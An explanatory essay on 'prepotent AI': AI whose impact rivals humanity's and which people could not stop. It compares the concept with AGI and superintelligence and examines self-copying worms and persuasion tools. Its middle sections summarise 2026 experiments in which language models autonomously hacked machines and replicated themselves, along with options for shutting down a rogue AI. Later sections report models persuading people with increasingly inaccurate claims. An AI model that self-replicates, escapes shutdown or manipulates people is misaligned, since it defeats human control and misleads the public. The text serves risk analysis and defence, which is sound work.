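# Prepotent AI without general intelligence or a single agent

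## What makes an AI system prepotent

Prepotent AI is artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way humanity could not stop. Critch and Krueger introduced the concept in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of twenty-nine research directions that bear on the risk of human extinction. They wanted a concept that would stay useful however AI technology developed. They presented prepotent AI as hypothetical because they judged the systems of 2020 too limited to pose a risk on that scale.

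Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machinery whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". By 2020 much of the technical research on catastrophic risk dealt with one AI system serving one person or institution, and many arguments assumed a machine with very broad intelligence. Critch and Krueger held that a system could escape human control without being generally intelligent or a single agent (a system that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives).

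### The definition, clause by clause

A technology must meet two criteria to be prepotent. The impact criterion requires its effects on the world to be at least as significant as humanity's transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A technology that wiped out a large industry would fall well short of this. The criterion applies whether the change is good or bad, so a change that most people welcomed could meet it.

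Critch and Krueger give no unit for "significance", and it is hard to see what the unit would be. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly says of a related definition that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would amount to in practice. The vagueness matters little in extreme cases, but two careful people could disagree about whether the criterion applies to a technology that would reorder a good part of economic or political life and leave the rest alone.

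The unstoppability criterion requires that no group of people existing at the time be able to stop or reverse the transformation. Either ability disqualifies a technology. For example, if people could halt the transformation but never undo the part that had already happened, the technology would not be prepotent.

This criterion includes a unanimity condition, which requires that stopping be impossible even if every human in the group suddenly agreed to try. The test therefore sets aside rivalry between states, commercial pressure, apathy and honest disagreement, and considers only whether people acting together would have the means. The word "suddenly" matters because the answer can change over time. A technology that a united humanity could switch off this year may be impossible to switch off five years later.

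Merely changing the nature of the transformation does not count as stopping it. Villagers who divert a flood from their houses into their fields have influenced the flood but have not stopped it. Critch and Krueger allow that people might still steer the effects of a prepotent technology to some degree, so evidence that humans can influence a system does not show that they could stop what it is doing.

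The definition does not specify how much harm stopping a technology may cause. If people could halt a technology only by shutting down most of the world's electricity supply, with enormous loss of life, it would not be prepotent under a literal reading, because they would still be able to stop it. On a web page introducing *ARCHES*, Critch describes prepotent AI more loosely, as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human effort, which would include the power-supply case. The looser wording has practical appeal, since an option that nobody would ever use offers little protection, but it does not define when "difficult" becomes "very difficult". The strict wording is therefore the better test, provided that the harm caused by stopping is stated alongside the answer.

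### What counts as one AI system

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The term covers simple tools, agents, groups of agents and "societies of machines". They do not assume that the units cooperate or compete, or that the people who built them did. A haulage firm's route planner and a supermarket's pricing program can therefore count as one AI system when studying their joint effect, even if the two programs never exchange a message.

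Critch and Krueger apply this idea to a hypothetical scenario in which two rival teams build AI systems, the systems go to war, and the fighting leaves the Earth uninhabitable. They treat the warring systems as a single aggregate system, which humanity fails to survive. Neither side's systems need to be prepotent on their own, and none of them needs to aim at this outcome.

A group of machines counted as one system can still be examined part by part. Elsewhere in the paper, Critch and Krueger distinguish multiple AI systems by "operational separation", meaning that each unit's sensors, processors and actuators are densely connected to each other but only thinly connected to other units. They warn against treating such a group as one agent, because that hides the problem of how the units divide their work. An engineer can therefore treat the same machines as many systems while someone studying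 their effect on the planet treats them as one.

Because the definition counts any collection of automated units, the claim that prepotent AI need not be a single agent is partly true by definition. Someone would still have to show that an actual collection could have an effect of the required size, and that the automated units would be responsible for it rather than the people and institutions around them. Critch and Krueger acknowledge a version of this difficulty. They ask whether a system that builds a second system has brought about the outcome if the second makes the Earth unsurvivable, and they leave the precise meaning of "bring about" as an open question.

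On whether prepotent AI is possible at all, their answer is "probably yes". They see no reason why human beings, as products of evolution, should be unsurpassable at controlling their physical surroundings. They then name three kinds of capability, any one of which might be enough:

- Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals in original research and engineering.
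- Replication speed is the ability to self-replicate and use up the Earth's physical resources too quickly for human civilisation to intervene, much as a virus can overwhelm its host.
- Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, whether suddenly or gradually.

These are three arguments that prepotence is possible in principle. Critch and Krueger don't assign them probabilities, and the amount of intelligence an AI system would need seems to differ a good deal from one argument to the next.

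### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The concept closest to prepotent AI is transformative AI, a term from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the definition take it to mean something much milder, in part because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution".

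Critch and Krueger describe prepotent AI as the subset of transformative AI that humanity cannot stop once it is deployed. This description is approximate, because Karnofsky compares transformative AI to a single revolution, whereas the impact criterion for prepotence refers to everything humanity has done to the Earth, which is a higher threshold if read literally. Some of the definitions of transformative AI collected in Maas (2023), *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, also already include change that is "practically irreversible", which leaves little difference between the two concepts.

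Karnofsky had already argued that AI might transform the world without general intelligence, by exceeding human performance in a fairly small number of domains. One of his examples was a system that speeds up progress in a few important sciences but remains limited elsewhere. Another was a leap in surveillance, made possible by machines that interpret large amounts of data with little human labour. Prepotence likewise does not require broad capability, but it adds the condition that people cannot stop the transformation.

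Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effect on the world. The term usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks humans can, but exact definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% using test batteries adapted from human psychology. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, partly on the ground that human cognition is not truly general.

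Superintelligence is a more demanding standard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Critch and Krueger accepted that the idea simplifies some arguments, since such an intellect seems both physically possible and quite capable of endangering humanity. But they chose a different starting point, partly because a system could threaten human survival with only some of the abilities on Bostrom's list, so an analysis limited to superintelligence would miss earlier dangers. Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would be unstoppable also seemed to them to rely on AI systems behaving roughly like rational agents, an assumption they thought unnecessary. They preferred to look for the smallest sets of capabilities that would be dangerous, which they called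 "minimum viable existential risks".

| Term | What the definition turns on | Does it require broad ability? | Is it unstoppable by definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Size of the effect | No | No, in the original version |
| AGI | Range of abilities | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence | Abilities far beyond the best humans | Yes | No |
| Prepotent AI | Size of the effect and human power to stop it | No | Yes |

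Critch describes prepotence as "weaker" than AGI or superintelligence. This is right in the sense that prepotence may require less ability, but it does not follow that every AGI is prepotent. An AGI that runs on one company's servers, and that the company can turn off, has changed nothing on a planetary scale and is easy to stop. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a commentary on an interview with Critch, questions whether superintelligence that is not prepotent is a meaningful idea. It is meaningful under Bostrom's definition, which describes an intellect without specifying where it is or what it can reach. Whether anyone could contain such a system is a separate and much harder question.

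In policy documents the more common phrase is "loss of control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition. Definitions differ on whether the AI must be smarter than humans or only a "sufficiently capable machine", and on whether the phrase implies that people cannot regain control. The report rates twelve published scenarios by severity and persistence, which roughly correspond to the impact and unstoppability criteria. Its most severe category covers outcomes such as human extinction, and the next covers events that people could still contain. The scheme therefore has no obvious place for a vast change that humanity survives but can never stop, which is a central case of prepotence.

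According to the 2026 international scientific assessment, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, loss of control may occur if systems learn to evade oversight and execute long-term plans. A collection of simple programs could be prepotent without either of these agentic abilities.

### Becoming prepotent after release

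Critch and Krueger say a prepotent AI deployment event occurs either when a prepotent technology goes into use or when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. They treat the two cases alike because the loss of human control from that point on may be much the same.

The paper illustrates this possibility with two hypothetical research groups. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning development online. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system, and inspecting either group's work at release would not have revealed one.

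A system could become prepotent without changing, because prepotence depends on what people can do as well as on what machines can do. Critch and Krueger describe how a conflict between humans could destroy resources or the capacity to coordinate, leaving people unable to control or survive a technology they had previously managed. Even thorough tests before release therefore cannot permanently settle whether a system is prepotent.

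The paper sets out three deployment events in a fixed order. First a technology becomes transformative, at which point humanity might still be able to stop or reverse the change. Then it becomes prepotent, and that ability is gone, although people may retain some power to direct the effects. Last it becomes unsurvivable, which means that it brings about conditions under which the human species cannot live. The order follows from the definitions. Every unsurvivable system is prepotent and every prepotent system is transformative, so if *t* stands for the time of each event,

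*t*(transformative) ≤ *t*(prepotent) ≤ *t*(unsurvivable).

A single release could be transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable all at once. A technology could also become transformative without ever becoming prepotent, or prepotent without ever becoming unsurvivable.

An AI system could be prepotent without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. A technology that produced this outcome could meet both criteria for prepotence.

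Critch and Krueger argued that prepotent AI would tend to be deadly unless people took great care. They called this the human fragility argument. Humans need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, along with oxygen, liquid water and complex food, while machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most ways of transforming the Earth would therefore kill us, and a prepotent system that nobody had made safe would likely transform it in one of those ways.

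The argument is strongest for a system drawn at random from all possible prepotent systems, but engineers don't choose designs at random, and both they and their customers want to survive. Critch and Krueger similarly say that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they decline to estimate how much would be enough. The argument gives a good reason to avoid building prepotent AI carelessly, but it doesn't establish a probability of extinction.

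### Unstoppable and merely unstopped

Many harmful things continue even though people could end them. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* takes up the example of driving to work from Critch's interview. Hardly anyone wants polluted air, and the exhaust would stop if every driver agreed to leave the car at home. But each driver gets the whole benefit of arriving on time, while the harm from the fumes is spread across everybody, so people keep driving.

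A coordination failure occurs when people could stop something by acting together but do not manage to. The unanimity condition distinguishes this from prepotence. If companies keep running an AI technology because each fears losing ground to the others, the technology may do immense damage, but it is not prepotent as long as all of them together could shut it down.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ, even though the damage is the same. Treaties, monitoring and changed incentives can fix a coordination failure at any stage, but none of them helps once a technology is prepotent, because even perfect agreement would come too late.

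Coordination failure can also lead to prepotence. People who could stop a technology put it off for ordinary reasons, and the technology spreads or improves until no one can stop it. The Future of Life Institute, which interviewed Critch, gives a similar summary of his view, in which existential risk is most likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems and their owners competing, in areas where industry has no incentive of its own to solve the problem. When such a scenario is called "unstoppable", readers need to know whether people have lost the ability to stop it or are still putting it off.

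### Four questions for any case

To judge whether a particular technology could be prepotent, it helps to take the definition apart into four questions.

The benchmark for the impact criterion is humanity's entire effect on the Earth. Many alarming events, including some that would dominate the news for years, fall far short of it. Showing how an AI system could spread is not enough to show that it could have an impact that large.

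One test is whether humans could stop the change an AI technology causes if they all agreed to. They would have to find the machines, cut their power, and do without what they provide, all in time. Slowing or redirecting the change does not count as stopping it. If stopping it is possible but ruinously expensive, the technology does not meet the strict definition, but the assessment should state the cost.

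A process may persist because machines resist interference or act too fast for anyone to interfere, because people depend on it, or because no one is willing to be the first to stop. Only some of these reasons meet the unanimity condition, meaning they would keep the process going even if everyone agreed to stop it. Several may apply to the same technology.

An AI system's generality and agency are separate properties, and both come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality on a scale whose upper levels run from mastery of several task domains to mastery of most, and then all, human cognitive domains. Greater generality does not automatically bring greater agency, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition of AGI based on human psychological tests leaves out autonomous agency. A system might therefore have broad abilities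 but do nothing until someone prompts it, or pursue a goal persistently with a single narrow skill. A collection of systems has to be assessed both as a whole and member by member, since the group can have broad ability even if no member does.

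## Software that copies itself

Replication speed seems to require the least intelligence of the three capabilities that Critch and Krueger thought might make AI prepotent. They argue by comparison with a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It takes cells apart for material to copy itself, and the animal dies as a side effect. The virus only has to overwhelm or circumvent the immune system, which Critch and Krueger call "a domain-specific problem". Self-copying software might likewise defeat humanity while being worse than humans at almost everything else.

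The comparison shows that a replicator can beat something more intelligent than itself, but it is less clear that beating human civilisation is a domain-specific problem. People can rewrite the software that a malicious program exploits, arrest its author, disconnect networks or unplug machines. A program with only one way of spreading would have to survive all of these responses, as well as any that people invent after it appears.

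### Copying rate and removal rate

A simple growth model shows what decides whether a replicator persists. Suppose that each copy of a program makes *b* new copies per day on average, and that people remove copies at a rate of *d* per day, so that a typical copy lasts 1/*d* days. While there are still plenty of machines to infect, the number of copies after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*),

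where *N*₀ is the number at the start. The population grows if *b* is larger than *d* and dies out if it is smaller.

If 100 copies each produce a new one every five days (*b* = 0.2) and last ten days on average before people remove them (*d* = 0.1), there will be about 2,000 copies after a month. If people remove them three times as fast (*d* = 0.3), about five will be left.

Growth slows as vulnerable machines run out. If there are *K* of them, and people clean machines without fixing the flaw that let the program in, the number of copies settles at *K*(1 − *d*/*b*). With the slower removal rate in the example, half of the vulnerable machines stay infected as long as both rates stay the same.

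Neither formula includes intelligence, though it can still matter a great deal because a more capable program may be able to enter more machines or hide for longer. But a crude program spreading among neglected computers can have the same ratio of copying to removal as a sophisticated one spreading among guarded computers.

### A worm that outlived its clean-up

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. One of the largest, Conficker, appeared in November 2008 and contained no AI. Some weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw that Conficker exploited. Around 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security.

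Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet domains formed a working group to fight the worm. The group tried to block the internet addresses through which the worm's author could send instructions to infected machines. When the author raised the number of possible addresses from 250 to 50,000 a day, the group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with more than 100 countries. It mostly kept the author from controlling the machines, but it could not clean them, which its members regarded as their biggest failure.

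Estimates of how many computers the worm infected vary with the method of counting. Fortune (2020) gives 15 million by 2009, while the security company Trend Micro puts the peak at up to 9 million. One year after the release, the Rendon Group reported between 5 and 13 million. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, long after the attackers had abandoned them. Fortune reports 400,000 in 2015 and about half a million in 2020. The rise may only reflect different ways of counting, but computers were still infected more than eleven years after the patch.

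Asghari and colleagues also compared 62 countries. In a typical country, infections grew quickly, levelled off around the end of 2010, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year, with a median decline of 37%. At that rate, one million infected machines would take about thirty years to shrink to one. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these made no visible difference to the rate of decline.

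Conficker nevertheless fails the unanimity condition, because people knew how to remove it. VentureBeat describes a hospital where staff wiped two infected imaging devices, but the worm returned within hours because the reinstalled software lacked the patch. The staff then took every infected device offline, patched them all and reconnected them one at a time, which took about a week.

Most owners had less reason to go to such trouble. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers thought a worm without a controller was too small a threat to justify the work. Health care accounted for 41% of Conficker infections in 2017, CyberScoop reports, and many older medical devices are hard to protect because they cannot run security software. The worm persisted mainly because of a coordination failure, and partly because people wanted to keep the machines running.

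### Language models as replicators

Conficker's author had to choose its methods of attack in advance, so a patch could block each one. Two studies in 2026 tested whether language models could overcome this limitation by devising a different attack for each machine.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., May 2026) reports more than 1,000 trials in which researchers instructed a model to break into a designated computer and install a working language model there, together with the software that lets it act. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead.

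| Model carrying out the attack | Model copied | Trials without a refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |

These rates leave out refusals, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 trials, so it succeeded in only 7% of all attempts. Refusals are weak protection, because users of an open-weight model can remove its safety training. The rates will probably soon be out of date, since the Claude figure rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

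In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help. The sequence of four machines took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers ended it. This was a single run, and such chains often fail. In repeated laboratory trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

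The targets were easy to break into. Each had one planted flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally install, and the researchers told the model which machine to attack. A target also needed a powerful graphics processor (GPU) and enough storage for the model. Few machines on the internet meet these requirements, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They tested whether models could replicate when told to, not whether a model would try on its own.

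Guan, Blanchard and colleagues went further in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) by building a worm that runs an open-weight model on the computers it infects. An attacker therefore pays nothing for each new infection, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to a model. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices.

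In seven days without human control, the worm gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to break into machines through flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Overall, just 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, but other copies kept returning to the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

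This network was easy to attack too. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. To save hardware, the researchers ran the language models on a shared pool of processors during the main trials, so the worm did not have to set up a new model on each suitable machine. They tested that step separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the main trials may therefore overstate how fast the worm spreads.

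In the growth model's terms, both studies measured copying with removal held at zero. The June worm took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly 16 machines. Its growth was closer to linear, but treating it as exponential gives four doublings and a rough estimate of 0.55 per day for the copying rate. At that rate, defenders would have to remove copies within 1.8 days on average to stop the population from growing.

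Companies are often slower than that. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. However, ordinary defences would lower the copying rate as well as raise the removal rate, and nobody has measured by how much. Guan and colleagues recommend faster patching and dividing networks into sections, so that one infected machine can reach only a few others. They left out features that would have helped their worm hide, but a real attacker would probably include them.

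### Could people shut it down?

If people could not remove the software machine by machine, they could try to cut off the networks and electricity it needs. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines some of the most drastic options that the United States could use alone and at short notice against an AI that has spread around the world and can function without human maintainers. Such an AI would be much more formidable than either of the 2026 replicators.

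The internet has no central switch. More than 1,500 exchange points connect its networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellite links and private connections would remain. Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale, and thinks closing all the exchange points alone is probably infeasible, even with optimistic assumptions about international cooperation.

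Shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more practical, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.

The paper also considers nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack.

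Any of these measures would cause severe damage. Financial systems, public safety, traffic control and much of industry rely on the internet, and Vermeer expects an unprepared shutdown to cause massive economic harm, but gives no monetary figure. A shutdown would push the copying rate towards zero but leave the existing copies in place, and people would have to clean the infected machines without using the internet to coordinate their work.

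These findings don't show that a replicator would meet the unstoppability criterion. Much of the difficulty comes from one country acting alone, whereas the unanimity condition supposes that everyone agrees. Network operators abroad would then cooperate, and no government would retaliate. People could also cut power to individual data centres, a local measure that Vermeer deliberately leaves out. They would not need a central switch if the owner of every suspect machine were willing to turn it off and wipe it before reconnecting it.

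Worms driven by language models are also easier to deprive of hardware than Conficker was. Conficker could run on almost any neglected Windows computer, but a 2026 language model needs a GPU. In the design that Guan and colleagues describe, infected machines without a GPU send their queries to machines that have one. They rightly point out that removing any single machine would not halt the worm. But a united humanity could target all the GPUs and stop making replacements, so the worm's supply would shrink as old hardware failed. This advantage may not last, because the smaller Qwen models can already run on high-end consumer hardware, as Air and colleagues note.

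For now, a united humanity could almost certainly stop software like this, although the clean-up might be slow and very expensive. A future replicator would meet the unstoppability criterion only if it could defend its host computers, or spread and do its damage before people could switch them off.

### From persistence to impact

Self-copying software is further from meeting the impact criterion. The WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year, around 0.01% of the world's annual economic output. Neither came close to matching humanity's transformation of the Earth, and Conficker had far less impact than either, although it infected millions of machines.

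The comparison with a virus is weakest on physical damage. A virus makes its copies out of the host's tissue, so replication itself does the damage. Software copies itself onto machines that people have already built and continue to power, so it can spread to every vulnerable computer in the world without changing the forests, oceans or cities. When Critch and Krueger describe replication speed as a route to prepotence, they mean systems that consume the Earth's physical resources. Neither of the 2026 replicators did this beyond using electricity and computing time.

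One way for self-copying software to close the gap would be to obtain materials and energy and build its own machines. Each new copy would then use up part of the planet, and the supply of hosts would no longer depend on human manufacturers. This would require self-sustaining industry, which is much harder to achieve than copying files.

A replicator might also have a large impact through machines that people refuse to switch off. Suppose it spread into the computers that run power grids, hospitals and payment systems, and changed how those systems worked. Owners might tolerate it because people would die if the systems were interrupted. The replicator would then last much longer than it could through its own defences alone, as Conficker did on hospital equipment. Under the strict definition it would still be stoppable, even though stopping it would lead to those deaths. It would also have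 to use the machines it occupied to do something on a planetary scale, and the ability to copy itself does not give it a way to do that.

A worm could instead do damage by wrecking infrastructure. The resulting deaths would be irreversible even if people later removed every copy. But a worm that brought down the electricity supply would also disable most of its own hosts. A disaster of this kind could also be terrible without being as significant as the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

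### Are these worms narrow?

Conficker was narrow, and its long survival shows that a replicator does not need general intelligence to persist. The 2026 studies are less clear evidence about narrow AI, because general-purpose language models drove the attacks. Guan and colleagues used a publicly available model without further training. The model's breadth probably helped the worm handle different operating systems and exploit flaws that were unknown when the model's training ended.

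The model was nevertheless far from AGI. Malformed code caused 66% of its failed break-ins, and the researchers had to supply technical information it lacked, as well as ready-made tools for installing new copies. The worm is better described as a general-purpose model doing a narrow job than as narrow AI or AGI.

The evidence that a replicator need not be a single agent is stronger. Each copy of the June worm planned and acted separately, and no copy directed the others. The worm spread through most of the network because many copies could try again where one had failed.

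## Persuasion tools that shape what people will agree to

A united humanity could almost certainly stop today's self-copying software, but persuasion tools could make people less likely to unite. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that software good at changing minds could do lasting damage well before anyone builds AGI. Kokotajlo worried mainly that people would become worse at reasoning together. This danger differs from Critch and Krueger's social acumen route, in which AI manipulates nations into giving up their resources, and the unanimity condition applies differently to the two.

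### Kokotajlo's forecast

Most of the tools that Kokotajlo describes already existed in weak form in 2020:

- Analysers help campaigners and advertisers design messages, for example by trying out different versions on different groups.
- Feeds select the news, posts and search results that people see.
- Chatbots talk to people directly. A company could build one to be engaging, attract millions of daily users, and later retrain it to promote an ideology.
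- Coaches follow a conversation between two people and advise one of them on what to say next.

He expected such tools to become powerful early because persuasion does not require AGI. A chatbot that makes a poor companion might still be a useful coach. Propagandists used to learn slowly from unreliable signs of success, but software can learn continuously from millions of conversations. Language models also make it easy to measure even something as subtle as a person's ideology, so developers can train a system to change it.

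Small improvements could matter too. Kokotajlo gives the example of an analyser that helps an idea spread at a 10% higher rate. If that advantage applied each time the idea passed from one group of people to the next, the twentieth step would bring in about 1.1²⁰ (nearly seven) times as many new followers as it would without the analyser, as long as there were still enough people left to convert.

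He predicted that ideological movements would use these tools on their own members as well as outsiders. Few people would ask a program to give them a bizarre new goal, but many might use one to become more faithful to what they already believe. Ideologies would then be harder to leave and better at spreading. The largest movements would have the most money and data for building tools, so he expected the world to have fewer, stronger ideologies. Societies would find it harder to notice and solve shared problems, including the risks from AI, and this difficulty could bring forward the point of no return.

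Kokotajlo labelled all this as speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so collective reasoning would get worse but not collapse. He thought there was a 5% chance that the issue was more important than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values.

One reader objected that rival persuaders would all push people towards the values that are easiest to adopt, which are probably widespread already. Kokotajlo answered that technology might change faster than the ideas best suited to it could spread. He conceded to another reader that he might have been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies rather than their hold on people. He also called part of his subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency", a mistake in retrospect. The essay is mostly about humans using AI to gain power over other humans, although he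 still thought an ideology that conquered the world with such tools could count as an unusual kind of AI takeover.

### What a conversation with a language model can change

Researchers have since tested some of his assumptions in large experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42% of the initial effect.

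The results partly support Kokotajlo's point about feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the persuader's replies. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 points. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. Tailoring arguments to personal information, which many people fear most, added 0.4 points.

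Instructing models to use facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made them less truthful. In the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The Llama result is good evidence that persuasion does not require AGI. It also complicates the prediction that there will be fewer ideologies, because a small movement can afford a model that runs on a laptop, although the movement may lack the data to train it well.

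In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in similar text conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
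| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching and could practise against the AI, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its lead vanished only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

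The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how many claims it makes, true or not. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought the other side had made things up.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 1.9-point shift from one conversation could still decide a close vote, but it is far from lasting control over what people believe.

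Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 UK adults to support real political petitions. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing models to rely on facts was among the best ways to change minds but produced the fewest signatures. The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. This fits Kokotajlo's picture of tools that strengthen existing commitments, although signing a petition takes far less commitment than devoting oneself to an ideology.

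### Ranking algorithms in social feeds

A feed algorithm is much narrower than a chatbot. It sorts posts, usually by how likely a user is to click or comment, and doesn't need to understand politics or pursue a political goal.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people who had been using the chronological one 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other party.

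Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite change. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after returning to a chronological feed. Turning off a persuasion tool may therefore leave some of its influence in place.

This may also help explain why earlier experiments found so little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that greatly reducing how much users saw from politically like-minded sources did not make them less polarised. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports that changing YouTube's recommendations affected what people watched but barely shifted their political attitudes. If an algorithm's influence builds up over years and then persists, a short experiment on long-time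 users could miss most of it.

Other researchers have changed how feeds are ranked instead of switching the ranking off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. The change was about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

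*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. Over six months, five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by an average of 1.5 degrees. The gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this small change would undo roughly two and a half years of polarisation.

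Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would write different posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also points out that experiments on individual users miss how an algorithm changes what others publish. Nobody has measured this system-wide effect, which is the one that matters most for Kokotajlo's forecast.

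### Limited attention and better defences

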